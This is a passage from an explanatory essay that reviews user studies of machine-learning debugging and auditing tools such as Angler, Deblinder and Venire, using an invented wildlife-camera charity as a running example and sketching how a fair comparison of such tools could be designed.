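Duplicates like these make a test score too high. Suppose the charity's engineer tests her model on 1,000 pictures, including 300 that it was also trained on. If it gets 99% of those 300 right and 90% of the other 700, its score is 92.7%, but it gets only 90% of new pictures right. Finding the duplicates is therefore useful to the engineer, whatever she thinks of the tool.

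The evidence is weaker for Symphony's main purpose, helping people in different roles share what they know. Interviewees had said that designers often couldn't see a model's data or results. In the tests, one main participant from each team operated Symphony, and participants said they would like to share their findings. But Bäuerle and colleagues didn't measure whether a designer or manager who received a page understood it. Some might have had trouble, because even a participant whose job was creating datasets wasn't sure at first what one chart showed.

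### What a tool can't decide

*Angler* asked its testers how they would spend an imaginary budget for having professional translators check 2,000 sentences. Most were unwilling to give numbers. They didn't have time to examine every group of sentences, and many wanted more information or wanted to change the groups.

All seven tended to prioritise groups that looked risky from their statistics, for example because users' sentences were unlike those the model had learned from. They found the statistics less convincing after reading some of the sentences. Some groups contained a lot of spam and automated messages. An engineer thought the team could deal with simple patterns, such as wrongly translated numbers, by generating more training examples, leaving the translators free for harder cases.

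The testers disagreed about sexually explicit messages. One person in a user-experience role would have given them lower priority than uses that fitted the company's values, such as helping small businesses. Another saw no reason to treat them differently if that was what people wanted to translate. Better charts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the product is for. Similarly, a chart can't show the charity's coordinator how bad a miss is.

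The study doesn't show whether the testers chose the sentences with the worst translations. The testers knew a little Spanish, but usually not enough to tell. The researchers say they weren't trying to find out whether the tool worked better than another one. They suggest that future studies give people a real budget and have translators check the sentences those people choose. That would be a much better test, especially if the translators also checked some sentences that nobody had chosen.

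### Measuring more than opinions

The Deblinder study used a model that was over 99% accurate at detecting whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. Paid crowdworkers looked at pictures the model had got wrong and wrote 163 short reports on why it might have failed. Ten practitioners then looked for patterns in the reports. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected that it had trouble with dark or tinted lenses.

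The researchers retrained the model to find out whether such suspicions were useful. They compared three ways of adding to its training data:

| Pictures added | Number |
|---|---:|
| Random pictures from the original collection | 600 |
| New pictures of people with and without glasses | 644 |
| New pictures that matched common suspicions, such as clear glasses or covered faces | 673 |

The third set gave the best results at almost every size of training set. The second set also helped more than the first, so new pictures were useful even when nobody had chosen them to match a suspicion. Without the second set for comparison, the researchers would have given the suspicions too much credit. The benefit shrank as the original training data grew.

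This is good evidence that the practitioners had identified real weaknesses, but weaker evidence for Deblinder, because an engineer who just looked through the failed pictures might have had the same ideas. The crowdworkers also had an easier job than the public would, since the researchers had already found the mistakes. The charity would have to find the missed animals before it could collect such reports about them.

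Deblinder also suggests that a tool doesn't have to start from interviews to fit how people work. Its requirements came from an existing theory of how analysts gather evidence and test explanations, yet all ten practitioners said that it matched how they looked for errors. Most of the ten were doctoral students in computing, and they may have said this to be polite, but people in the other studies had similar reasons to be polite.

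The interviews for Venire could even have led the researchers to give up on the tool, because five of the eight moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed thought disagreements were fairly rare. An earlier study of moderators on Reddit, a large discussion site, had found that two people judging the same comment disagreed 23% of the time. The five may have been right about their own communities, some of which had few moderators or simple rules. But as one of them pointed out, moderators seldom know what their colleagues have decided, so they can't notice most disagreements, just as the ranger has trouble noticing missed animals.

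The interviews helped more with the details. The researchers showed moderators two mock-ups. Five preferred a formal vote and one preferred non-binding suggestions. Several asked for a place to leave notes about a case. Four thought the tool could help train new moderators, which the researchers had not expected. The final design had a formal vote and case notes, and the researchers tested it as a training tool.

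They tested the prediction model separately, on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. For some of these comments, a computer picked one of the five ratings at random to stand for a moderator's decision. If the model predicted that most people would disagree with this decision, the computer added a second rating, and a third if the first two differed.

When just over 30% of the comments went to such a panel, decisions matched the majority of the five raters about as often as they would have if every comment had gone to a panel. For 1,000 comments, that is roughly 300 second opinions instead of 1,000, plus any tie-breaks. On a smaller and more realistic set, in which crowdworkers applied a real community's rule against rudeness, about 60% of comments had to go to a panel. On both sets, using the model to choose comments for panels worked better than choosing them at random.

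However, consistent decisions aren't necessarily right. The researchers compared the panels with the majority opinion, which may not be the reading a team needs, as the labellers' disagreement about tails showed. Three of the moderators hoped that seeing disagreements would lead their teams to clarify the rules, which would be more useful than outvoting Ben. The simulation couldn't test whether teams would do this.

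Six moderators then used Venire for about 20 minutes each. They acted as new moderators of another community and judged real comments from it, but had no real colleagues to vote with. Five said that the model's predictions influenced whether they called for a vote, and four sometimes used the predictions as a reason not to call one. One said they "would probably just go with what the model predicts" if they felt unsure and the model seemed certain.

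This saves work when the model is right. When it wrongly predicts agreement, an unsure moderator decides alone and the disagreement stays hidden. The researchers asked how people used the predictions, but in this part of the study they didn't report how often the predictions misled people.

Neither of these measurements shows whether the interviews were worthwhile. Deblinder's design didn't start from interviews, and Venire's makers had the idea of predicting disagreements before they spoke to moderators. The evidence for the parts that the interviews did shape, such as the formal vote and the notes, is what people said about them. None of the five studies compared how many errors people caught in their everyday work with and without the tool.

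### From one person's comment to another's change

Most of these tools help someone notice a problem that somebody else may have to fix, and a report that satisfies its writer can still be useless to its reader. *WeAudit* (2025) is a system that helps ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in generative AI and describe it for the people who build such systems. The researchers consulted both groups before designing it. Users then tried it over three weeks, and the researchers interviewed practitioners about it. Asking the intended readers is a clear improvement, but interviews can't show whether engineers would use the reports to fix problems.

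*FeedbackLogs* (2023) proposes a way to keep track of what happens next. The idea is to add a record to a model's documentation that states how the team collected feedback, what people said, and how the team used it to change the system. The charity might write an entry like this:

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| How the charity collected the feedback | The reviewer asked both rangers about last month's alerts |
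| What someone said | A ranger said that night alerts near the well were nearly always goats |
| What the engineer tried | She corrected the labels and retrained the model, which cut false alarms from 490 to 340 but raised misses from 20 to 24 |
| What the charity decided | The coordinator kept the old model, because she considers a miss as bad as 50 wasted drives |

The ranger would see that somebody had taken her comment seriously, even though her alerts stayed the same. The tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's chats had no such record, so they couldn't find out what had happened to a particular comment. The engineer would also benefit, because a successor who had the same idea next year would know why the charity had rejected it.

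A log can't make anyone act on a comment, and keeping it takes time. It would also need to include comments that led to no change, because otherwise a reader would see only the successes and conclude that the charity always listened.

### What a fair comparison would require

To learn whether role interviews lead to better tools, researchers would need to compare tools designed with and without them. Two teams with similar skills could each build a tool for the same job, such as finding the animals that the charity's cameras miss. One team would interview people in the relevant roles, while the other would spend the same time and money on something else, such as studying past errors or improving an existing tool. If the second team had less time, the first team's tool might be better because of the extra work rather than the interviews.

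The researchers would then randomly assign each tool to people whom neither team had interviewed. Everyone would receive the same amount of training, then use their assigned tool in their normal work for several months. Someone would independently check a sample of pictures, including those that raised no alert, to establish what there was to find. The researchers should record the errors people caught, the correct outputs they rejected, the time they took, and whether anyone fixed the problems they reported.

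One batch of pictures per tool would not be enough to compare the tools. Suppose reviewers with the first tool find 12 of the 20 missed animals in their batch, and reviewers with the second find 8 of the 20 in theirs. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least this large could still occur about a quarter of the time. With the same rates over five batches each (60 out of 100 against 40 out of 100), it would occur less than 1% of the time. These figures assume that the chance of finding one animal doesn't depend on whether another was found, but some reviewers have sharper eyes than others, so the study would also need plenty of reviewers.

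A full comparison would also need more than two design teams. With only one team on each side, one tool might be better just because its team had a better programmer. Using more teams would be expensive, which probably helps explain why researchers settle for hour-long sessions with a prototype.

None of the five studies makes such a comparison, though other studies may. The tweet-labelling experiment by Ara and colleagues comes somewhat closer, because it compared three screens, one of which was based partly on interviews. But the screens differed in too many ways to show what the interviews contributed. The experiment did measure preference and accuracy separately, and found that the volunteers' favourite screen didn't make them significantly more accurate, which a study that asked only about preference would have missed.
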